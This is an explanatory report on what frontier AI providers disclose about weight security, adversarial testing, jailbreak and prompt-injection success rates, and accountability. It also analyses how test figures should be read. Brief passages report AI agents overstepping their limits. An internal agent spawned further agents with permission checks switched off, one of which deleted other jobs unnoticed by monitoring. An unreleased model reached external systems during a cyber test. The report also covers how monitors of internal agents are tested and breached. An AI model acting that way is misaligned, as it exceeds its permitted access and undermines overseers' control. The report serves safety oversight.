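# What AI providers can be made to disclose about their security, adversarial testing and accountability

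## What is there to disclose, and to whom?

AI providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that develop AI models and offer them to others. The most capable general-purpose models of their time are called frontier models, though each law sets its own threshold for the term. The provider builds the model, secures it, tests it and decides when to release it, so it has most of the information about how well this was done. Disclosure means sharing some of that information with people outside the company.

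Much of this disclosure remains voluntary, although California and the European Union have passed laws that compel some disclosure about severe risks. Providers have not become more forthcoming voluntarily. Their average score on a yearly transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria changed between those years, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

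### Security, adversarial testing and accountability

A provider's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the provider. The provider also holds its users' data, which may include medical questions, source code and business plans. A security policy sets out which employees can access the weights and the data, whose approval they need, and how the company would detect an intruder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, also counts sabotage of a model and unauthorised use of the provider's computers among the security risks.

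Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its output or monitoring accounts. In a common form of the test, testers start with requests that the model ought to refuse, such as one for help with a phishing website. They disguise each request, perhaps by adding a misleading suffix or encoding the text, and send it to the model. A person or a second model judges whether the answer counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that got past the safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that researchers often use the same name for the share of requests for which at least one attack worked. Testers who try each request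 many times can therefore report a much higher rate for the same model.

Accountability mechanisms let someone question a provider's decisions and act on the answers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) cites a definition in which one party must justify its conduct to a forum that asks questions and passes judgment. Some of these forums are inside the company. Nvidia's safety rules require a business-unit leader to approve any model in the second-highest risk class and an independent committee to approve any model in the highest, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence. Internal mechanisms also include channels through which employees can report concerns without fear for their jobs. External mechanisms include incident reports and review by people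 the provider does not employ.

### The documents

Outsiders mostly meet this information in four kinds of document. A safety framework is a provider's standing statement of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Its typical rule has an if-then form: if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, then the provider will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. A system card comes out with a particular model and covers its abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. (Many providers still call it a model card, an older name for much the same thing.)

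An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, such as a theft of weights or a model causing serious harm. The definition of an incident is not fully settled. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* proposes common definitions but leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents its rules cover.

An audit is an outside check of a provider's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. An audit report gives the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state the scope of the work, the auditor's degree of confidence, the reasoning, and recommended fixes. They also want it to list what the auditor left out and why, including cases where the company refused access. Audit reports are the rarest of the four documents because frontier AI has no standardised external audits yet.

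### Policy, result, evidence and verification

Any of these documents can contain statements of very different strength. A provider that writes "we attack every model before release" has disclosed a policy. If it adds that 2% of the attacks succeeded, it has disclosed a result. The evidence for that result is the requests, the model's answers and the scoring rules, which would let someone else recalculate it. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for deploying a model. That is a policy about which results to disclose, and a reader has to check the system card to see whether the company followed it.

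Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Disclosure and verification can each happen without the other. A provider may publish thousands of test transcripts that nobody examines, and an auditor may confirm a claim from logs that the public never sees. The table gives invented examples for each of the three subjects.

| | Policy | Result | Evidence | Verification |
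|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Only named employees may copy the weights | Two unauthorised attempts last year, both blocked | Access logs, alarm records | An outside firm tries to reach the weights and compares its attempts with the logs |
| Adversarial testing | Testers attack every model before release | 2% of attacks succeeded | Requests, answers, scoring rules | An evaluator rescores the answers and runs new attacks |
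| Accountability | A safety committee can stop a release | The committee delayed one model | Minutes, approval emails | An auditor interviews the members and matches the minutes to release dates |

Even good evidence for a reported test does not show whether the provider ran other tests and left them out. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and it applies equally to security breaches and decisions to overrule a committee. NTIA also observes that "disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." Even a true and complete disclosure has consequences only if regulators, courts, customers or the public act on it, so who receives the information matters as much as what it contains.

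### The four recipients

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that a regulator or legislature has to choose what a company discloses, when, to whom and on what legal grounds, rather than treat disclosure as a yes-or-no matter. The paper covers algorithms for decisions such as lending and hiring, where companies fear that applicants will game the system and rivals will copy it. Much of the reasoning also applies to frontier models, with attackers in place of applicants.

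Some regard disclosure to the public as the gold standard. It lets journalists, researchers, voters and ordinary users compare providers, switch products and press for new laws. But competitors and attackers can read the same material, and much of the technical detail means little to readers without training. Members of the public also have no right to ask follow-up questions. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people and found that 28% of end-users said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. The last two groups were small, at 94 and 56 people, and the researchers found the policymakers mainly through personal contacts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

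The customers considered here are the businesses and public bodies that build a model into their own products or work. A provider can show them more than it publishes if they first sign a confidentiality agreement. They also have leverage that the public lacks, because a large buyer can take its business elsewhere, insist on a fix, or write a promise into the contract and sue if the provider breaks it. But few of them could test a frontier model thoroughly on their own, and the confidentiality agreement stops them from warning anyone else.

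Outside evaluators have the skills to test a model or examine a company's practices, and to judge whether the provider's account is accurate. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). But evaluators usually depend on individually negotiated contracts for access, and Brundage and colleagues note that the provider can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Cofone and Strandburg add that any intermediary acting for the public has its own interests, and advise paying attention to how auditors are funded.

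Regulators can compel answers where a law gives them the power, compare providers, and impose penalties. They can also receive sensitive material without publishing it. Governments have accepted in principle that providers can share some information with them but not with the public. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), companies committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to be transparent with the public and to give further detail to trusted actors, including their home governments. Regulators tend to lack staff with the technical knowledge to judge what they receive, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the checking.

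Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that providers use internally, recommend giving the public high-level or redacted summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail. Under their proposal, a provider could also tell auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, then publish that information after a short delay.

The public can still be told something when details are kept confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists options for what to publish after an outside review, ranging from nothing, to an announcement that the review took place, to detailed findings. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a similar range for research. Even its most restrictive option requires researchers to register that they are withholding something and why, which lets outsiders tell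 a withheld result from a test that nobody ran.

### One finding in four versions

Suppose a provider's testers write 500 requests for help with cyberattacks, disguise each one and send it once. Ten get through, so the finding is that a safeguard failed in 2% of attacks.

The public might read that sentence in a system card. It shows that the safeguard exists, that the provider tested it and that it is imperfect, but not how much protection it gives against somebody who keeps trying. If every request has the same 2% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^*K*, or about 87% for a hundred tries. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same calculation for a 1% chance and 392 tries, the number used in one published attack, and get 98%. But the published sentence would also be true if ten of the requests got through every time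 and the other 490 never did, in which case the rate would stay at 2% however often the attacker tried.

A bank that plans to build a customer-service assistant on the model could learn more under a confidentiality agreement. The provider might tell it that each request was tried only once, that the output filter was on, that eight of the ten successes used encoded text, and that a fix is due next month. The bank could then block encoded text itself and suspend accounts that keep attempting attacks. It does not need the ten working attacks, and the provider has good reason to withhold them, because a leak from any one customer would make them public.

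An outside evaluator does need them, along with the other 490 requests, the model's answers and the scoring rules. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a scale for how much of the safeguard itself the evaluator also sees. It starts with only a list of safety mechanisms, then moves on to the filters and measurements of how well they classify. It ends with the filters' thresholds and the classifiers' weights, which the evaluator may be able to view only in a monitored environment.

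An evaluator who has the answers can check the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured success rate equals, on average, the true rate times the share of real successes that the judge recognises, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share of them that it wrongly flags. If a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a measured rate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.1%. If it misses half of the real successes and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 4%. The evaluator should also read the requests. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. This doesn't break a provider's rules on any reasonable reading, so a model that answers it has not failed.

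A regulator could receive the evaluator's full report, along with a record of who accepted a 2% failure rate, whether the safety framework had set a limit beforehand, what the provider fixed, and which incidents have occurred since release. Where the law allows, it can order further tests. It can also require several providers to run the same test with the same number of tries per request, because failure rates are hard to compare when the number of tries differs. If every try has the same, independent chance of failure, a safeguard that fails 2% of the time on a single try will fail at least once in eleven tries about 20% of the time. Two providers with equally strong safeguards could therefore report failure rates that differ by a factor of ten.

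## What do providers say about how they protect their models and data?

Most of what providers publish about security concerns theft of the model weights. No protection stops every thief, so a security claim means little unless the provider also says which attackers it expects to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, has become the common reference point. It defines five security levels (SL), each based on the most capable attacker that a company at that level could probably keep out.

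| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, with the theft as a top priority |

RAND also describes concrete measures for each level, but offers them as information for security teams rather than as a standard.

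### Which levels providers aim for

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its AI division, Google DeepMind, recommends a security level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for severe misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation. Google added this level to the scale, and it consists of SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

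These are goals, and Google does not state in the framework which level its current models have. It says only that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended baselines. Google follows RAND's goals and principles but not its concrete measures, so another company could aim for the same level with different controls. The extra measures in SL2+ "may include, for example" background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response.

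Google also allows itself to go below the recommended security level. It can accept a model's security as adequate if, for example, the security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Showing that a model lacked the recommended protection would therefore not be enough to show that Google broke its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the higher bar for misuse but criticises the reliance on internal judgment. The problem is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most providers attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to significant actions.

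The framework is more useful where Google gives its reasons, because critics can dispute them without seeing confidential controls. Google argues that SL2+ is enough for a model that helps with biological weapons, since the groups that would gain most from it are unlikely to be very capable thieves. But a more capable group could steal the weights and post them online for others to use. For cyberattack models, Google accepts that well-resourced states might be interested, but expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks higher security would hold back innovation too much.

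Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. For its own models, Anthropic uses a standard it created, ASL-3. Its February 2026 risk report describes the aim as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, adds that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can currently stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

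The exclusion of insiders is wider than the word "sophisticated" suggests. Anthropic defines insiders as "sophisticated" if they have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. This definition is based on permissions rather than skill, and it includes the people best placed to steal a model. Until May 2025, the company excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" in the public history of its policy. The company made the change in the same month that it first released a model under ASL-3.

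*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at broadly SL3, a level that should withstand insider threats. That looks generous given Anthropic's own list of exclusions. Anthropic does count "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it protects against, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critic's post, pointed out that these would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds offer Anthropic's models. A reply from Anthropic's side under the post said this threat was out of scope, citing the May 2025 revision. The dispute was partly about what Anthropic had promised, which readers ought to be able to settle from the policy itself.

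### The controls they describe

Anthropic's February report lists ten controls on the weights. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Because the weights are several terabytes in size, the limit makes copying them slower and easier to notice. Another requires a second employee to approve access. Employees' devices run only pre-approved software, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Even if someone steals valid credentials, the system should reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

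This description specifies the type of control but not its strength. Anthropic gives no figure for the speed limit, the number of people with access or the number of exceptions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

Anthropic has been more exact about how it monitors AI agents inside the company, where an agent might sabotage a model or help somebody steal it. The August report says that its monitors review 25% of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic in which models use tools. It also describes an incident that the monitoring missed. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions caused it to start more agents with permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many other jobs, and staff found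 out from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

OpenAI's published statements focus more on conditions than on specific controls. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, notes that High capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber or AI self-improvement trigger security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the higher "Critical" level. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its safety and security practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

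Three months later, OpenAI said it was tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). "Tightening" is too vague to show what changed, but the pause is a definite step with a real downside for OpenAI.

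Meta's 2025 framework promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which allows Meta to limit protection because of cost. xAI's framework of the same year was more specific in naming an attacker, a motivated non-state actor. Both companies have since published fuller versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine companies. Z.ai, a Chinese provider, has not published a safety framework, and neither have Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response arrangements, but outsiders have no framework to judge them against. Z.ai openly releases the weights of many of its models, so theft matters less for those models, though their users' data still needs protecting.

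### What an outsider could check

The table sorts some of the statements above into intentions, descriptions and testable claims, and shows how rarely the public could check them. An intention is something a provider plans or recommends. A description names a control that the provider says already exists. A testable claim is precise enough that one counterexample would disprove it.

| Statement | Kind | Who could check it |
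|---|---|---|
| Google recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research | Intention | Nobody until Google has such a model, then an auditor |
| OpenAI is tightening network access | Intention | An auditor who sees the settings before and after |
| Google runs penetration tests on its infrastructure | Description | An auditor who reads the results |
| Anthropic limits the speed of outgoing data | Description | An auditor who sees the limit and tries to exceed it |
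| Only pre-approved software runs on Anthropic employees' devices | Testable claim | A tester with one of the devices |
| Privileged cloud users at Anthropic log in again every hour | Testable claim | A tester with such an account |

The public can check whether a company keeps to a published timetable. Anthropic (2026) maintains a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with target dates and a log of every change. One target is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The company says it redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

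In April 2026 Anthropic set out to study how its work would run under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside and matching physical protections. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records both the original deadline for the first phase, 15 May, and the later one, 30 September. In October the company announced that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the goal, but that it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". Because the log keeps the earlier version of the goal, outsiders can see the delay and the missing work on physical security, though they cannot tell from it how well the prototype works.

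### User data

Providers' safety frameworks concentrate on protecting model weights, while their privacy terms, contracts and security certificates usually cover user data. Data retention concerns both. Anthropic has offered many customers "zero data retention", under which it does not keep their requests, but it is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. It says this is because an attacker can split a cyberattack or a weapons project into requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic also reports attacks in which somebody used a customer's stolen account or key against that customer's own systems. It caught several only by looking across many requests over time.

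The argument is reasonable, and such detection is standard practice in corporate security. But it exposes customers to a new risk, because a thief could steal the data that the provider keeps. A hospital or bank would want to know who at the provider can read the stored requests, whether the system logs each access, and when the provider actually deletes the requests. An auditor can at least test the retention period by looking for a request that should have been deleted after 30 days.

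### Reporting flaws

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out where outsiders can report a flaw and what the company will do next, and a bug bounty pays them for the report. Security teams developed both for ordinary software, where a typical flaw might let one customer read another's files. A model can also misbehave while all the software around it works correctly. The best-known example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. A programme limited to software bugs would not cover jailbreaks.

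Anthropic runs a jailbreak bounty with hundreds of participants. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's bounties also cover catastrophic risks. Google lists bug bounties among the safeguards it may use for dangerous models.

Anthropic has since compared its bounty hunters with its own automated attack system. The test paired eight questions from its biological-weapons bounty with three generations of the filters meant to block such requests. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. To check the scoring, outsiders would need the fuller write-up that Anthropic has promised. The result also covers only one kind of flaw, since a system that attacks biological filters will not find a careless supplier or a badly configured server.

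Researchers who test a model's safeguards without an invitation may breach the provider's terms of use, and the provider could close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked providers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend the accounts of people doing it. A bounty offers these protections only if its rules include them. Without a promise not to suspend accounts, a researcher could report a jailbreak properly and still lose the access needed to check whether the fix works.

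### A breach at Anthropic's suppliers

In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a breach at companies that supply it with data labellers, the contractors who write and rate answers for training. A few labellers had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview with no filters blocking biological-weapons requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. It says nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

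Anthropic published its detailed account on 14 August, about four months after the tip, in its second risk report. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported April breach, probably the same one, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch. Neither The Next Web nor the security blogger's commentary mentions a separate notice to customers. Even if Anthropic is right that no customer data leaked, customers might have wanted to know that a supplier's staff could use a restricted model for two weeks before anyone noticed.

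The August report disclosed a larger failure on the same platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of the labellers' traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations. After excluding its own teams' work and deliberate red-teaming, Anthropic was left with 62 flagged transcripts, and staff who read them found no clearly concerning misuse.

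Anthropic published its first risk report in February, while the filters were still off. It now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. So a provider can mislead readers in good faith when it does not know where its controls have failed. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

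The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing much more than it had to, assuming it is not leaving out the worst. Some members of Congress have been less willing to assume this. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and reported three security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered questions about which period and models the review covered and whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents. The lawmakers also still wanted to know whether Anthropic had told any government body or the affected parties.

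## What do providers report about adversarial testing, and what is missing?

The test runs the lawmakers asked about were cybersecurity evaluations. Providers report most of this testing in system cards, which mix adversarial tests with capability tests. A capability test measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards off so refusals do not hide its abilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports adversarial tests with safeguards off and on. The two products are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. With safeguards off, the model wrote working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts against part of an older version of the Firefox browser. With Fable's safeguards on, one outside team spent 74 hours without getting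 a complete exploit from the model alone. A reader who misses the safeguard setting could come away with opposite impressions of the model, depending on which result they see.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic names the outside firms that attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours, sent more than 6,500 requests and tried to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws in an isolated environment. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some manual, and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 questions. It obtained useful information on two of the 100 "dual-use" questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and on none of the 100 harmful ones. Anthropic gives hours only for Trajectory Labs and does not say how many times Gray Swan's attacker tried each question.

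Trajectory Labs reported eleven possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that none was a real failure. In one case the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers had used only requests that Anthropic's rules also permit, and six of those sessions produced no working exploit. The remaining four did, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own. Its verdict depends heavily on this expectation, but it reports no test of it. Still, Anthropic published enough about the eleven cases for readers to dispute its verdict, which they couldn't have done if it had reported only that no attacks succeeded.

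What counts as a successful attack depends on the provider's rules, and these change. In its explanation of the rules for the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected to block many activities that are routine for security professionals, because it could not yet tell who was authorised to do them. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which a tester could get Fable 5 to do only by beating a safeguard. When an attack success rate falls after such a change, part of the fall may be because fewer answers are forbidden.

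Anthropic also runs an automated attacker, a model without safeguards that can query the target up to 400 times per task. The attacker is told when a filter blocks it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program checks whether it achieved its goal. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the attacker succeeded against it in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber work. For Fable 5.1, it removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded the model that looks for cheating. It also reran the whole test on three older models, which makes the comparison fair. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

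OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports jailbreak tests that attack the model without the filters OpenAI adds in its products. The tests therefore measure only one layer of protection, and the attacks probably succeed more often than an ordinary attacker's would. For one test, AI attackers wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, to check that the model had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks.

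In another test, attackers could adapt their approach to the model's answers. OpenAI reports these results by number of attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. This is more useful than an average over single attempts for anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

In a separate post about preparing the model for release, OpenAI said that Astra refused 91.5% of attacks in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell from the 8.5% that got through and Anthropic's 5.4% which company's product is harder to misuse, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI's figure covers the model's own refusals. Anthropic's attacker faced the filters, had up to 400 queries per task and had to complete the task to succeed.

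The 59% figure may also exaggerate the progress. OpenAI warns in the system card that older models do badly on its fixed prompts partly because the attackers wrote those prompts to break them, and the 59% may come from similar prompts.

### Google, xAI and DeepSeek

Google splits its reporting between documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews". Its latest flagship entry is Gemini 4 Argon, whose card was updated on 13 October 2026. Google can also report on severe risks separately. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misaligned models. Using two documents is fine, but a reader who finds only the card could conclude that Google ran fewer tests than it did.

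According to the AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of AI agents, Google says that "external raters" help to red-team the Gemini app but does not name them. Readers therefore cannot judge how skilled or independent these testers were.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use and loss of control, along with the model's abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. DeepSeek has disclosed much less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison from July of that year, found no reported biology or chemistry tests for DeepSeek's R1 model, against more than ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Since R1's weights are public, outsiders can run attacks of their own. They cannot find out this way whether DeepSeek tested the model before releasing it, or what it knew when it decided to go ahead.

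### What a reader needs to know

STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, lists what a reader needs to interpret an evaluation. The researchers wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but most of it also applies to adversarial testing. A provider should explain which threat the test represents and what result would have caused concern. It should also describe how the testers built and scored the test, which version of the model they used, which safeguards were on, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. The results need a measure of uncertainty and something to compare them with, such as human performance.

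For an adversarial test, readers also need to know how much effort the attackers made, how many tries they had at each target and what the provider fixed afterwards. The table shows some of these details for two of the tests above, based on each company's description.

| What a reader needs | Trajectory Labs' attack on Fable 5.1 | OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes: a named outside firm | Partly: automated attackers based on internal red-teaming |
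| Effort | Yes: about 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | Partly: number of attempts, but no time or computing power |
| Model version | Partly: the final version, unless outside testers had an earlier one | Partly: the model's name only |
| Safeguards | Yes: on | Yes: production safeguards off |
| Tries per target | No | Yes: results by number of attempts |
| Scoring | Yes: a working exploit, with the disputed cases explained | Partly: whether an answer could meaningfully help with harm, but not who judged |
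| Worrying result | Partly: a definition of a "critical" jailbreak | No |
| Fixes | No | Partly: a general statement that OpenAI retests old jailbreaks |

Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. It gives the example of a technique that is easy to find and turn into an attack, works on many tasks, and adds a lot to what the attacker could already do. The statement may therefore not cover a dangerous jailbreak that only a few experts could find.

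A common complaint is that providers don't state a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes biology tests from the card Anthropic published in November for the next version of the model. On one task, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz, a blogger, agrees but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion. A company that has not set this number in advance can raise it each time the scores rise.

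Readers also need to know who did the scoring. In one of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, the model under test also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Anthropic disclosed this in the card and reported that the method had been checked against cases reviewed by experts. Sample answers would let readers assess the scoring themselves. Under the EU's code of practice, providers give such samples to the regulator. Publishing the test items themselves, however, could help attackers or spoil the test.

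### What 300 failed attacks would prove

If a provider reports that 300 attacks on a safeguard all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. If each attack independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. With any higher success rate, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. When all *n* attacks in a test fail, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

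If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.01%, the provider would need to run about 30,000 attacks without a success. Even then, an attacker with 100 tries could have a nearly 1% chance of succeeding at least once.

Gray Swan also gave its attacker 24 scenarios involving code with a known vulnerability, and got no working exploit in any of them. By the same calculation, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%, if the scenarios are a fair sample. For the 100 harmful questions, the bound is about 3%. The calculation can't be applied to Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests, because many requests can be steps in a single attack and Anthropic does not give the number of separate attacks.

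OpenAI's card also reports results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in material such as a web page. Astra withstood 99.79% of individual attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. With 100 independent tries, an attacker would get through at least once about 19% of the time, compared with 98% for the predecessor. The improvement is large either way, but the 19% figure is a better guide to the remaining risk for a company whose AI agent reads thousands of web pages.

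All these figures assume the tries are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 300 failed attacks were ten ideas with thirty slight variations each, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together. The provider has then effectively run ten tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 26%. The 63% can also be too high, because a safeguard may fail every time on a few requests and never on the rest.

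*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers, while those that disguised the request in a fixed way almost always failed. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may therefore be much more likely to succeed on the fiftieth try than on the first. The researchers had three other models recheck every apparent success and took a majority vote. This removes false alarms but does not recover successes that the first check missed, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher than the reported ones.

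However, if a provider suspends users after a few suspicious requests, an attacker may be unable to try 100 times without opening new accounts. A test on an account that the provider has exempted from suspension would miss this protection, which is another reason to report what access the testers had.

The attackers' skill and time matter as much as the number of tries. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 after more than 1,000 hours of red-teaming had produced only a handful of successful jailbreaks, SC Media reported. Within about three weeks, a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models came back with a new classifier, a filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

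A thousand hours of testing is a serious effort for a company, but 500 members of the public will match it if they each spend two hours on a new model. Almost 1% of attempts may still get past the fix, so a persistent attacker could succeed. That figure covers only one technique, and somebody who knows about the new filter will presumably look for another.

### Late reports and later changes

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google later published a card, but it gave no details of red-teaming. Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety testing. He also suggested a more innocent explanation, that Google might now be withholding results until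 a model is available to all its users.

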